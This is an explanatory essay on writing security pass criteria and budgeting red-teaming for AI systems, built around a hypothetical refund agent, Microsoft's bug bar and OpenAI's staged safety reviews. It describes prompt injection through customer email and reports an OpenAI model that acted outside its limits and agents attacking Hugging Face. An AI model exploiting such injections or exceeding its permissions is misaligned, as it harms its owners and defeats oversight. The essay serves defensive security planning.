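# Setting Security Pass Criteria Before Building an AI System, and Budgeting the Red-Team Work

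## What a security acceptance criterion is and what a red-team test shows

A security acceptance criterion is a written condition that a system must meet before its developers may release it or move it to the next stage of work. A release gate is a point that the project cannot pass until the system meets the criteria set for that gate. For AI systems, much of the evidence on whether a criterion is met comes from a red team, a group of people or AI systems assigned to attack the system so that its owner learns how it fails.

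A company can pay for a red team without ever writing an acceptance criterion. Suppose the system is ready, the launch is eight days away, and the red team has just reported eleven findings. Two look bad, several are embarrassing rather than dangerous, and one of the attacks worked in three of forty attempts. Nobody agreed beforehand on what would count as failing, so the people in the meeting have to work out how serious the findings are while also deciding whether to launch, and most of them want to launch. They may still decide well, but they can judge the report only by the impressions they formed that afternoon.

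Several groups advise setting criteria earlier. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends that stakeholders answer the question "What does good look like?" at a project's inception and also name what they cannot allow the system to do. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a five-step process for evaluating safeguards, the technical measures that stop users or attackers from getting harmful behaviour out of an AI system. In the first step, developers state the requirements the safeguards should satisfy. Researchers who measure AI systems use a related practice called preregistration. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, considers it best practice for evaluators to document and approve their experiments, and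 even to draft reports of the results, before they start work on the model. Similarly, a criterion is pre-committed when developers fix it in writing before the work to be judged begins and state a rule for any later change.

### An agent that gives refunds

In a hypothetical example, a shop uses an AI agent to handle its customer-service mailbox. The agent reads customers' email, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to 200 dollars. Anyone with an email address can send it text.

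That openness exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make an AI system act against its user or owner by hiding instructions in material it reads. In its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes the weakness to generative models taking in data and instructions through one channel. The model receives the shop's rules and the customer's complaint as one run of text, so it may follow a sentence in the complaint as though the shop had written it.

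An attacker would most obviously want money from the agent, and the cap limits the size of each theft but not the number of thefts. An attacker might also want the order records, which hold other customers' names, addresses and purchases. NIST mentions the risk that an attacker gets a model built into an email program to forward messages to an inbox the attacker controls. Somebody with a grudge might only want the agent to stop working, or to turn away customers the shop owes money. The mailbox is also valuable because customers trust what comes from the shop's address.

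A refund can also be wrong without an injection, as when a customer falsely tells the agent that a parcel never arrived. The shop could reasonably count that refund as a security failure or not, but its red team needs the answer before it starts counting, and AI testing has no settled default. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and lists what it means to "break" a model among the questions that depend on context. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed published work on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests its developer has forbidden. They found that researchers seldom set out their criteria for success.

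A universal jailbreak is a single method that overcomes a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. It matters most for general-purpose chat models, whose safeguards have to cover many subjects. The refund agent's nearest equivalent would be a single wording that works on any order, which anyone who finds it can reuse or share.

### Red team, benchmark, penetration test

The "red" in "red team" comes from Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, according to Majumdar and colleagues. In computer security, a red team plays the enemy of a whole organisation. NIST's glossary entry *red team exercise* describes a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, and NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* includes the aim of showing what works for the defenders.

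AI red-teaming is usually smaller in scale. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) reports that in most exercises on generative AI, organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, and invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour. The organisers then analyse the evidence to reduce the misbehaviour and test future models. The chip maker NVIDIA staffs its team with offensive-security professionals and data scientists, and describes red teaming as a small part of a working security programme. The search is open-ended because testers decide what to try next based on what they have already seen, and a good tester may end up testing something nobody had thought to check.

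A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The shop might keep 300 stored emails and run every new version of the agent against them. Some of those emails could be hostile, and the set would still be a benchmark, because the attacks stay the same while the agent changes. This makes results easy to repeat and compare across versions, but it also limits what they cover. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score, and it leaves red-team testing out of its guidance on automated evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) also says that benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but recommends them to organisations short of time or expertise.

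Penetration testing is a method for testing ordinary software. NIST's *penetration testing* collects definitions in which assessors, working under specific constraints, try to circumvent a system's security features, often by combining several weaknesses to gain more access than any one of them would allow. The target has explicit rules about who may do what, so a tester who reads a forbidden file has clearly succeeded. The refund agent's mail server and order database need this sort of test too, but finding no flaws there tells the tester little about whether the agent will pay a stranger who words his request cleverly. To find that out, testers have to try to sway the model's judgement, and the same email may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth.

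### What the results show

A reproducible red-team finding proves that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and accept it as valid. A report with no findings is much weaker evidence. CSET points out that red-teaming cannot guarantee the absence of a vulnerability, though people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. It recommends treating the results as a snapshot taken under specific conditions. NIST adds that current evaluations may miss vulnerabilities that attackers with more time, resources or luck could find. If the shop's red team finds nothing, the result reflects both the agent's security and how hard the team looked, and the owner can't separate the two unless the report gives the hours and skills involved.

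A clean result has some value as evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research lab of the security company APIsec, calculates that for a fixed set of 520 prompts, finding no failures is stronger evidence than finding one when the failure rate being tested is one in a hundred, and weaker when it is one in a thousand. The calculation assumes that the trials are roughly independent, but successive attempts by a tester who learns from each one are not. Even so, it weakens the common claim that only failures are informative.

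Many exercises also report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, of a stated kind and effort, that achieve the attacker's goal. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) calls it a standard metric across the literature. The kind and effort are easy to leave out, but the rate means very little without them. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence, will normally do better than an attack copied from last year's list. The rate also depends on how successes are counted. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack works on one try in a hundred and the tester makes 392 tries at each goal. If one success is enough to count the goal as achieved, the reported rate is about 98 percent. Kaur argues that such a rate belongs to the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat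 model and the sampling together, so a change in any of the last four changes the rate even though the model stays the same.

### Three forms a criterion can take

The refund agent's owners could write their criterion in at least three ways (the figures are as invented as the shop):

- By severity: the shop does not launch while it has an open finding that it rates "high" or worse, and "high" includes any refund that nobody was owed.
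- By rate: fewer than one in a hundred hostile emails, drawn from an agreed set, lead to such a refund.
- By effort: a skilled tester with no inside knowledge needs at least 40 hours to obtain one.

Software companies have long used the severity form. The best-known example is Microsoft's "bug bar", a project's written table of flaw severities. This form requires no statistics, only a rating scheme that people apply honestly. However, an agent can pass because the red team barely searched for flaws. A team that spends one afternoon on the agent will probably leave no high-severity findings open, so the criterion has to include a minimum amount of testing.

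The rate form suits a system on which attacks succeed only some of the time. It needs an agreed definition of an attempt and enough attempts to estimate the rate reliably. Even a low rate may offer little protection when an attacker can retry freely. At one success in a hundred, a person who sends the shop two hundred emails can expect about two refunds, unless something other than the model detects him first.

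An effort-based criterion assumes that the system will break and sets a threshold for how much time or money an attacker must spend to break it. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, a trade-press account of the AI Security Institute's first trends report, says that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, even as safeguards improved. If that is the normal condition of AI systems, a criterion that allows no bypass at all will stop every launch or, more likely, lose its authority the first time somebody waives it. An effort threshold can still distinguish a weak system from a stronger one. But attackers can reuse what works, so the first unowed refund may take 40 hours to obtain and the second may take only a copied email. The criterion therefore has to specify whether the threshold applies to the first break or to every break.

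A project can use all three forms together, but whichever it uses, it needs a procedure for when the system fails a criterion and the company still wants to ship. An exception is a recorded decision, by a named person, to release despite an unmet criterion. NVIDIA says that, ideally, anything outside its own security rules should be there because management filed and approved an exception.

### Capability thresholds are a different thing

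The companies that build the most capable general models publish safety frameworks with thresholds, but not all of these thresholds are acceptance criteria. A capability threshold marks the point at which a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, for instance because it could give real help to somebody making a biological weapon. An acceptance criterion is the standard for judging whether those safeguards, once in place, are good enough. Evaluators measure capability by trying to get the model's best performance, whereas attackers test safeguards by trying to get past them. CSET notes that people often call both kinds of testing "red-teaming".

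*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades thresholds for indicators of risk separately from thresholds for the controls that address them. The version of Anthropic's framework it reviewed had something close to an acceptance criterion. It called for red-teaming to demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely" to be able to "consistently" extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm. The review found no quantitative threshold for these safeguards, which leaves "highly unlikely" and "consistently" open to interpretation.

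The refund agent needs an acceptance criterion even if its model is far below every capability threshold, because a model of ordinary ability can pay 200 dollars to the wrong person.

### Where the disagreement lies

People who accept these definitions still disagree about how to use them. Some would set the bar before building starts and never lower it, because they think a meeting eight days before launch is about the worst place to choose one. Others would also set a bar early but would revise it as the developers learn what the system does and how it breaks, since a bar written without that knowledge may guard against the wrong thing. Still others would keep red-team results out of the pass-or-fail decision, arguing that a red team's job is to find failures and that finding few doesn't justify shipping. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) raises a related concern: it grants that the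 practice has value but warns that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater". Much of the dispute depends on questions that evidence can at least partly answer: how far the software industry's experience with release gates applies to AI systems, whether anyone can write a threshold that a test can show was met or missed, whether teams keep to written criteria once the release date arrives, and how much adversarial testing a project has to pay for before the result deserves any weight.

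## The case for setting the bar before building and never lowering it

The clearest written statement of this view concerns ordinary software. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) is a set of security steps that its product teams follow from planning to release. It has been mandatory since 2004, and Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* credit it with reducing vulnerabilities in the company's flagship products. Microsoft's 2012 planning guidance, *Phase 1*, tells each team to write down its bug bar at the start of a project and says the bar "must never be relaxed", even as the release date nears.

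On this view, before a team builds a product, it should decide what the product must withstand, and after that it may only make the standard stricter.

### From the first meeting to the final review

Each project that falls under the SDL gets a security adviser when it starts. The team negotiates its bug bar with the adviser and needs the adviser's approval. The adviser may add stricter requirements to suit the project, but the guidance doesn't mention a power to loosen requirements. From then on, the team rates every security flaw against the bar and records the rating in its bug-tracking system. Only the team and its security advisers can look up unfixed flaws there, and they can do so at any time.

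The ratings come from a table. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* has four levels: critical, important, moderate and low. Three of its entries for servers, slightly shortened, show how it works:

| What the attacker gains | Who can do it | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code of their choice on the server, or gets more privilege than intended | Anyone, remotely, without logging in | Critical |
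| The same | A remote user who has logged in | Important |
| Briefly knocks out a server in its common configuration, with an effort about as large as the effect | Anyone, without logging in | Moderate |

If the attacker in the last row has to log in first, the rating drops to low. The sample's definitions suggest that this is because a login implies the system keeps some kind of log, which the owner can use to identify the attacker. The table has no column for the cost of a repair or the days left before release.

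That omission is deliberate. In *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, an MSDN Magazine article, Sullivan (2010) lists what programmers and managers usually consider when deciding which bugs to fix: how much code they would have to retest, how close the release is, how many users the change would affect, and whether the bug is holding up other work. Sullivan, who worked on Microsoft's SDL team, thinks these are good reasons for ordinary bugs but not for security flaws. An attacker will exploit a hole even if the team found it a week before a milestone.

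Sullivan also describes DREAD, the method that the bug bar replaced. Whoever reported a flaw scored it from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and averaged the scores. In his example, a developer and a tester score the same database flaw. The developer thinks an attack would take expert knowledge, on a page few people use, and arrives at 3.8. The tester knows that free tools automate the attack and that the few people affected are administrators, and arrives at 10.0. They give the same reason for their damage scores, but the developer writes 5 and the tester writes 10. The team fixes the flaw if the tester finds it first, but probably ships the product with it if the developer does.

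With the bug bar, the person filing the flaw chooses its effect and scope from fixed lists, and the tracking software fills in the severity rating. The team may raise that rating but not lower it. Someone still has to judge, for instance, whether an attacker can read information from anywhere on a server (important) or only from known locations (moderate). But a disagreement over that is about what the attack does, so another test can often settle it.

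Unfixed flaws come up again at the Final Security Review. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, the guidance for the release stage, advises teams to plan this review for four to six weeks before release. The security team assigned to the project carries it out with the product team's help. They recheck the threat models, which describe who might attack the product and how, along with the output of the security tools and the flaws that the product team deferred or rejected. A team that postponed fixing a serious flaw therefore has to defend that decision to someone outside the team. The review can take from a few days to six weeks, so one begun four weeks before release can delay the release. A team that falsely claims to have passed fails immediately, and its executives are informed.

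### Exceptions, and what "never" covers

A product can still ship with a requirement unmet. A team that can't meet one may ask the adviser for an exception, and the adviser may grant it if the overall risk is tolerable. The project then passes "with exceptions", which the team must log and correct in the next release. If they can't agree, the adviser withholds approval, and the team either does the missing work or escalates to senior management, with a written account of the risk and the reasons for accepting it. Under Microsoft's current guidance, *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, each exception also has an expiry date, and the request goes to a level of management that matches the risk.

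The rule against lowering the bar still matters when exceptions are allowed. If a team redefines "critical" in launch week, the flaw drops off the list of things that block release, and next year nobody will know that there was a decision to make. If the team gets an exception instead, the flaw keeps its rating, and a manager has to accept a risk rated critical in the company's own table. That is a real burden on the manager, though it shrinks if signing becomes routine, and Microsoft's guidance gives no figures for how often its advisers and managers approve exceptions.

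The rule also constrains a project more than it constrains the company. In 2010, according to Sullivan, Microsoft's internal teams had to fix every security flaw rated above low before release. The stricter 2012 guidance doesn't allow a release to pass its final review with any known vulnerability, even one of low severity. The current guidance gives a milder example, in which teams must fix critical and important flaws within a specified time. It still tells teams never to relax a bar once they have set it, but also to maintain the bar, including the severity of each type of issue, as threats change. These instructions are consistent if the bar can only be raised, or if changes apply only to the next project, but the guidance doesn't specify which.

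Microsoft (2026) sounds even more flexible about AI. It describes its AI security policies as "living documents" that adapt to research and real incidents, and argues that requirements have to leave development teams room to fit them to their own case. Much of this is compatible with never lowering the bar, since a team that learns of a new attack can add it to the list, but the parts that would let a team require less are not.

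A rule against lowering the bar also gives teams a reason to set a low one, because they will be held to it at launch. Microsoft addresses this by requiring the adviser to approve the bar and allowing them to demand a higher one. A company that adopts the rule without such an adviser will probably end up with criteria that its product would have met anyway.

### Whether early changes are really cheaper

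The most familiar argument for setting criteria early is that it saves effort. Microsoft's planning guidance says that a project's first stage is the best time to build in security because doing so then disrupts plans and schedules least. This reflects an old belief among software engineers that a problem takes more effort to remove the longer it stays in a system.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested the belief that issues take more effort to resolve the longer they are left. They found no evidence for it in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, where resolving issues in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than resolving them soon after they arose. They warn that new processes which promise to catch problems sooner are therefore not guaranteed to help.

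This weakens any defense of early criteria that relies on a general law that problems get harder to fix over time. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that some decisions become hard to change because other people build on them. Menzies and colleagues looked at the effort spent on issues that teams did resolve. A team that discovers in the last month that its whole design gives strangers too much power may live with it, and then there is no repair effort to measure. Early criteria therefore save little effort if they only prompt the team to correct a faulty line of code in March instead of September, but they may save a great deal if they change who has to log in or what one part of the system may do on behalf of another.

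### Whether commitment stops reinterpretation

Setting the bar early also makes results harder to reinterpret, and this benefit doesn't depend on repair costs. Once a company has spent a year's money on a product, the people who spent it will read an ambiguous report generously. In the launch meeting described earlier, one attack had worked in three of forty attempts, and somebody will point out that thirty-seven failed. If the team had agreed at the start that fewer than one hostile email in a hundred may succeed, and the forty attempts came from the agreed set, then the attack's 7.5 percent success rate means the system has failed. The people in the meeting can still decide to launch, but they can't call the result a pass.

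Scientists have tried a similar remedy called preregistration, in which they post their plans before collecting any data. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) explains that this should stop two habits. In HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), researchers find a pattern in the data and write it up as though they had predicted it. In p-hacking, they choose how to analyse the data in light of what it shows, often to make a result statistically significant. Product teams can do similar things. A team might decide, after reading the red team's report, that it had only ever meant to prevent thefts above 100 dollars. Or it might keep ordering rounds of tests until the rate looks good.

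The evidence that preregistration works is mixed. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) compared experiments on psychic ability, where the effect may not exist and a high share of positive findings is therefore suspicious. The data supported 16 percent of 100 hypotheses preregistered with a unit at Edinburgh University, and 46.6 percent of 204 hypotheses from unpreregistered experiments in the same journals. Nobody assigned the studies to the two groups at random, so the gap may partly reflect other differences. But van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and found no lower share of positive results among the preregistered ones. The preregistered studies were better planned, though, in that they more often calculated how large a sample they needed and typically had larger samples.

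Wiseman and Watt suggest that the difference arises because most psychology registries leave researchers to police themselves, while the Edinburgh registry's administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study. The administrators have sent nearly all submissions back for revision. They publish each plan, and nobody may alter or withdraw it after testing begins.

Economists have also found that detail matters in preregistration. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in fifteen leading economics journals. It concluded that preregistration frequently comes without a full analysis plan, or without enough detail to constrain what researchers do afterwards. In another version of the paper, by Brodeur and Cook, preregistered studies as a whole looked no different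 from the rest, but those with a complete plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

Researchers sometimes depart from a plan even after registering it. Wiseman and Watt cite research showing that in about a third of preregistered clinical trials, the published main outcome differs from the registered one.

If the analogy holds, writing a criterion early does little by itself. Writing "The agent will be reasonably secure" on day one, for example, would not constrain the launch decision at all. A commitment seems to bind when it is detailed, somebody outside the team has checked it, and others can see any later change. Microsoft's severity table, adviser and final review meet these conditions in some form, and they are a better argument for its arrangement than the word "never".

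Preregistration does not guarantee a good study. Wiseman and Watt point out that their preregistered experiments may still have poor randomisation or flaws that let participants pick up information by ordinary means. Similarly, a team can commit at the start to a weak set of attacks, test against exactly that set, and pass honestly.

### Disputes and budgets

Early criteria are also meant to settle arguments before the product team knows which flaws its system will have. The team has a stake in a low bar from its first meeting, but it can't yet shape the rule around those flaws. Hiring experiments suggest that the order matters. When evaluators committed to the value of credentials before reviewing any applicants, bias against women disappeared.

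The refund agent's owners face a dispute of this kind over whether a refund that a customer gets by lying about a lost parcel counts as a security failure. On day one, they can argue about it in general terms and write down an answer. If they wait until launch week, they will know that the red team got, say, nineteen refunds this way and two by any other method, and anyone who wants to launch will have a motive to argue that lying customers are the fraud department's responsibility.

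The argument about budgets is less dramatic, and I think it is underrated, since a criterion that nobody can afford to test is worthless.

Microsoft's planning guidance recommends an early security plan that states the time and resources each activity will need, including the final review. Its early risk assessment identifies the parts of a product that outside testers must attack. NetSPI, a security firm that tests AI products for Microsoft and so has an interest in the matter, says that without a structured framework any such testing would have been ad hoc, with no way to set its scope or judge severity.

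If the shop's pass criterion is that a skilled tester must need at least 40 hours to obtain a refund it doesn't owe, the shop has to pay for at least 40 hours of skilled testing. That is a full working week for one person, and the team will need more time to fix what the tester finds and test again. If the owners choose the criterion only eight days before launch, they won't have enough time to do this work.

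### The refund agent on day one and in launch week

Microsoft has extended its bug bar to cover AI, so the shop could build on existing criteria. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement on attacks against machine-learning systems, and Microsoft (2023) added three categories of AI vulnerability to its severity ratings. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without anyone clicking anything. If the attack needs at least one click from a user, Microsoft rates it as "important". If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats this as a content problem and assesses it separately. Microsoft also reserves the right to change these classifications at any time.

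An email that gets the agent to reveal another customer's address is plainly critical by this table. A refund the customer isn't owed fits less neatly, because the money comes from the shop rather than another user, but an adviser would probably rate it critical too. If an employee had to approve each refund with a click, the rating might fall from critical to important, which would still block the release under the standard Sullivan described.

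Now suppose the owners write on day one that nobody whose only access is sending an email may obtain a refund the shop doesn't owe or see another customer's data. They know attackers have found a way past the safeguards of every system the AI Security Institute has tested, so they can't plan on a model that never falls for a trick. They have to design the system so that a fooled model can do little harm.

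This changes the design in several places. Customers would sign in before the agent discusses an order, and the agent could read only that customer's orders in the database, since a model can't leak a record it can't fetch. The model would file refund requests instead of issuing refunds itself, and an ordinary program would check that the order exists, that the customer paid, that the carrier has no record of delivery, and that the shop hasn't already refunded it. Refunds would go only to the card used for the purchase. The team would also build a copy of the shop with invented customers, which testers could attack months before launch without affecting real orders.

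The system could still fail the test, because the carrier's records may be wrong or a thief may have a real customer's password. But setting the criterion before building has changed the design that the red team will attack.

If the owners write the same sentence in launch week, they will find that the website has no customer sign-in, that the help page offers refunds by email, and that the agent holds a password to the entire order database. They can still reduce the risk quickly by cutting the cap from 200 dollars to 20, rewriting the agent's instructions, filtering the incoming mail or having an employee approve each refund. Switching refunds off would fully satisfy half of the criterion, but would remove the feature they built the agent to provide. The other half would remain unmet, because an agent that can look up any order for anyone who writes in can still be tricked into revealing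 one.

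## The case for revising the bar as the system becomes known

The shop could write its criterion on day one because it knew what the agent was for. A company training a general-purpose model knows much less, because it discovers many of the model's abilities during training and some only after people start using it. Attackers also change their methods from month to month. People who favour revising the bar argue that early criteria may therefore test the wrong thing, and that passing them may give the system's owners too much confidence in it.

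In 2023 the UK government advised companies to specify risk thresholds in advance, but warned in the same document that new capabilities and risks can appear while they develop and deploy a model. Developers' own policies usually allow for revision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that companies may update their policies as they understand the risks better.

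### Abilities that turn up late

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a detailed example involving a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first released the model only to its own staff, for limited use. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside its limits. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught the behaviour, so the company paused access.

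Many safeguards for AI assistants judge one action at a time and either allow it, block it or ask the user to approve it. A model that works for days can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce something nobody would have approved. A test with a lower permitted rate of forbidden actions would also miss this, because it would still count single actions.

OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention. OpenAI reported these results itself,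 and the replay covered only situations it already knew about. Still, its conclusion that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" is hard to dispute.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi thinks this kind of iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but not if they keep patching the latest symptom. The same worry applies to revised criteria, since passing a test built from last month's failures may show only that those failures are gone. OpenAI says, without giving figures, that doing better on such tests led to safer behaviour in use, which is some evidence against the worry.

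OpenAI also tightened its requirements mid-project. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that on 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached its "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI already required monitoring when models of a certain capability used tools in reinforcement-learning training or evaluations. It extended that monitoring to all of Astra's tool use and required the strictest security for all work involving the model. A significant number of Astra jobs stayed paused until they could meet the new standard.

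### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the practice that emerged after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. A model goes through three stages. In research, OpenAI trains and tests it in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, people outside the company can use it. A model must pass a safety review to advance, and not every model does. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example.

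The company relies on four layers of protection:

- alignment, or training the model to behave as its developers intend
- sandboxing
- safeguards that block particular actions
- monitoring

If one layer fails, the others should prevent or limit the harm, or at least alert somebody. OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. During research it can't yet trust the model's alignment, so it depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring, and it believes frontier training should have no live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continuously red-team the containment. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the internet, workplace chat, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Sandboxing then protects less, so OpenAI leans more on alignment, system-level controls and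 live monitoring.

A single bar for the whole project would not suit this arrangement, because the same weakness might be tolerable in a sealed sandbox but unacceptable in a model that can read employees' messages. OpenAI's reviewers therefore ask at each stage whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, may review their answer, and a board committee oversees the process.

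Microsoft also releases ordinary software in steps, first to the team that built it, then to all employees, then to outside users who have opted in, and finally to everyone. However, a build must pass its required security tests before these steps begin, whereas OpenAI uses the early stages partly to find out what it should test. Microsoft's current guidance does share one premise with the case for revising the bar, which is that the security requirements teams define at the start change throughout a product's life as its functions and the threats to it change.

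### What should exist before a training run continues

OpenAI applies similar thinking during the research stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI believes developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

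Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's guidelines for what a safety case should contain have three parts, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* summarise.

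Developers check training data by hand and by machine, and adjust graders to penalise cheating. They run worst-case stress tests and track whether the model recognises it is being tested. They repeatedly red-team the sandboxes and every service the model could reach, using checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They monitor runs live and keep records that nobody can alter.

Staff record dissents and hold "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist approve the run. The developers need to be able to pause the run and return to an earlier state, and they need a complete account of the remaining risks.

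**Investigations.** When a model misbehaves, staff look for the root cause and also work out how well they detected the problem.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. An argument that was sound for the last model may therefore fail for the next one. Anthropic has published only sketches of safety cases. It says a full one could run to hundreds of pages, with detailed quantitative assessments, and would ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

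Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers usually decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment, then argue that the system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. He thinks that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. He also points out that safety engineers usually consider harm from intended use, not from attack, so a developer who uses this format for a security criterion has to add attackers to it. His account offers some support for both setting criteria early and revising them later, because safety work begins at the start of development and continues until the system's owner retires it.

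*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that six weeks after calling safety cases an aspiration, OpenAI announced that staff had to link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. The term probably means something less here than it does in aviation, unless the science advanced very quickly that autumn. thezvi thinks the full list of guidelines would be far ahead of current practice but still would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

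### Which requirements have numbers

Some of OpenAI's requirements are specific enough for a test to decide, but the ones that govern whether a model advances mostly are not.

| Requirement | Form |
|---|---|
| Raise an alert once monitoring surfaces concerning activity | Number: 30 minutes, as an aim |
| Pause the activity if staff can't rule out a top-priority alert | Number: 30 minutes, though staff judge what rules it out |
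| Cut off a job's output after an instruction to stop it | Number: 35 seconds at most |
| Keep frontier training off the live internet | Yes or no |
| Get senior approval for a training run | Yes or no, though the approvers use judgement |
| Block a run when the model too often recognises tests | Threshold that the developer sets |
| Show "stronger evidence" of aligned behaviour | Judgement |
| "Sufficiently minimize" the risks of a High-capability model before release | Judgement |
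| Show that combined protections suffice for the next stage | Judgement |

The three numbers all concern how fast people and machines respond once something has gone wrong, not how much attack the safeguards must withstand. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, but that figure is not a standard.

Outsiders have mostly relied on judgement too. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices under which developers start or resume training runs only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine, for example, the claim that strong red-teaming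 does not get the models to subvert their safeguards. This should make the judgements more credible, but people can still disagree about how strong the red-teaming has to be.

When a bar is worded vaguely, readers can't tell whether a revision has raised or lowered it. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that under the original Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the company scored each risk as low, medium, high or critical before and after safeguards, and could release only models that scored medium or below. The 2025 revision kept two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* allows the release of a High-capability model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the revision drew on what the company had learned from testing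 and made the requirements stronger. The revision also moved AI persuasion out of the framework and into other policies. thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warned that the official list of changes was incomplete. The revision may well have been an improvement, but without a complete list, outsiders had to work out what OpenAI had given up.

### The reply: a rule that lets the bar move one way

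People who favour a fixed bar can accept most of this and still keep their rule. They would fix three things at the start: the outcomes that attackers must not achieve, the severity table, and the rule that turns test results into a pass or a fail. The attacks could still change. Anyone running the tests could make the bar stricter without approval, but loosening it would require an exception. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) supports starting early, arguing that developers can do risk-management work before the final training run and that this reduces the burden.

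For the refund agent, the owners would keep their original rule about refunds and customer data, and each month's new attacks would go into the test set.

In both of OpenAI's examples, the company made its requirements stricter, which the one-way rule would have allowed. The examples are good evidence that a project must be able to raise its bar partway through, but they don't show that it must be able to lower it. For the long-running model, OpenAI could probably have written down the right outcome before training ("the model does not act beyond its permissions"), even though it didn't yet know which tests would reveal a breach.

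But the rule allows people to tighten the bar without requiring them to, so a team that never looks for new attacks can keep passing an old test. The rule needs fixed dates for refreshing the attacks, and OpenAI's reviews between stages are sensible times to do this. It also needs to limit who can tighten the bar and when, because a tester who can add any requirement in launch week can stop any launch.

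It can also be hard to tell whether a change makes the test stricter. Suppose the shop requires that fewer than one in a hundred hostile emails succeed. Its testers send 400 and 8 succeed, so the agent fails with a rate of 2 percent. Somebody then adds 600 old attacks that the agent already resists. Now 8 in 1,000 succeed, or 0.8 percent, and the agent passes even though the test contains more attacks than before. The shop can prevent this by applying the limit to each type of attack separately.

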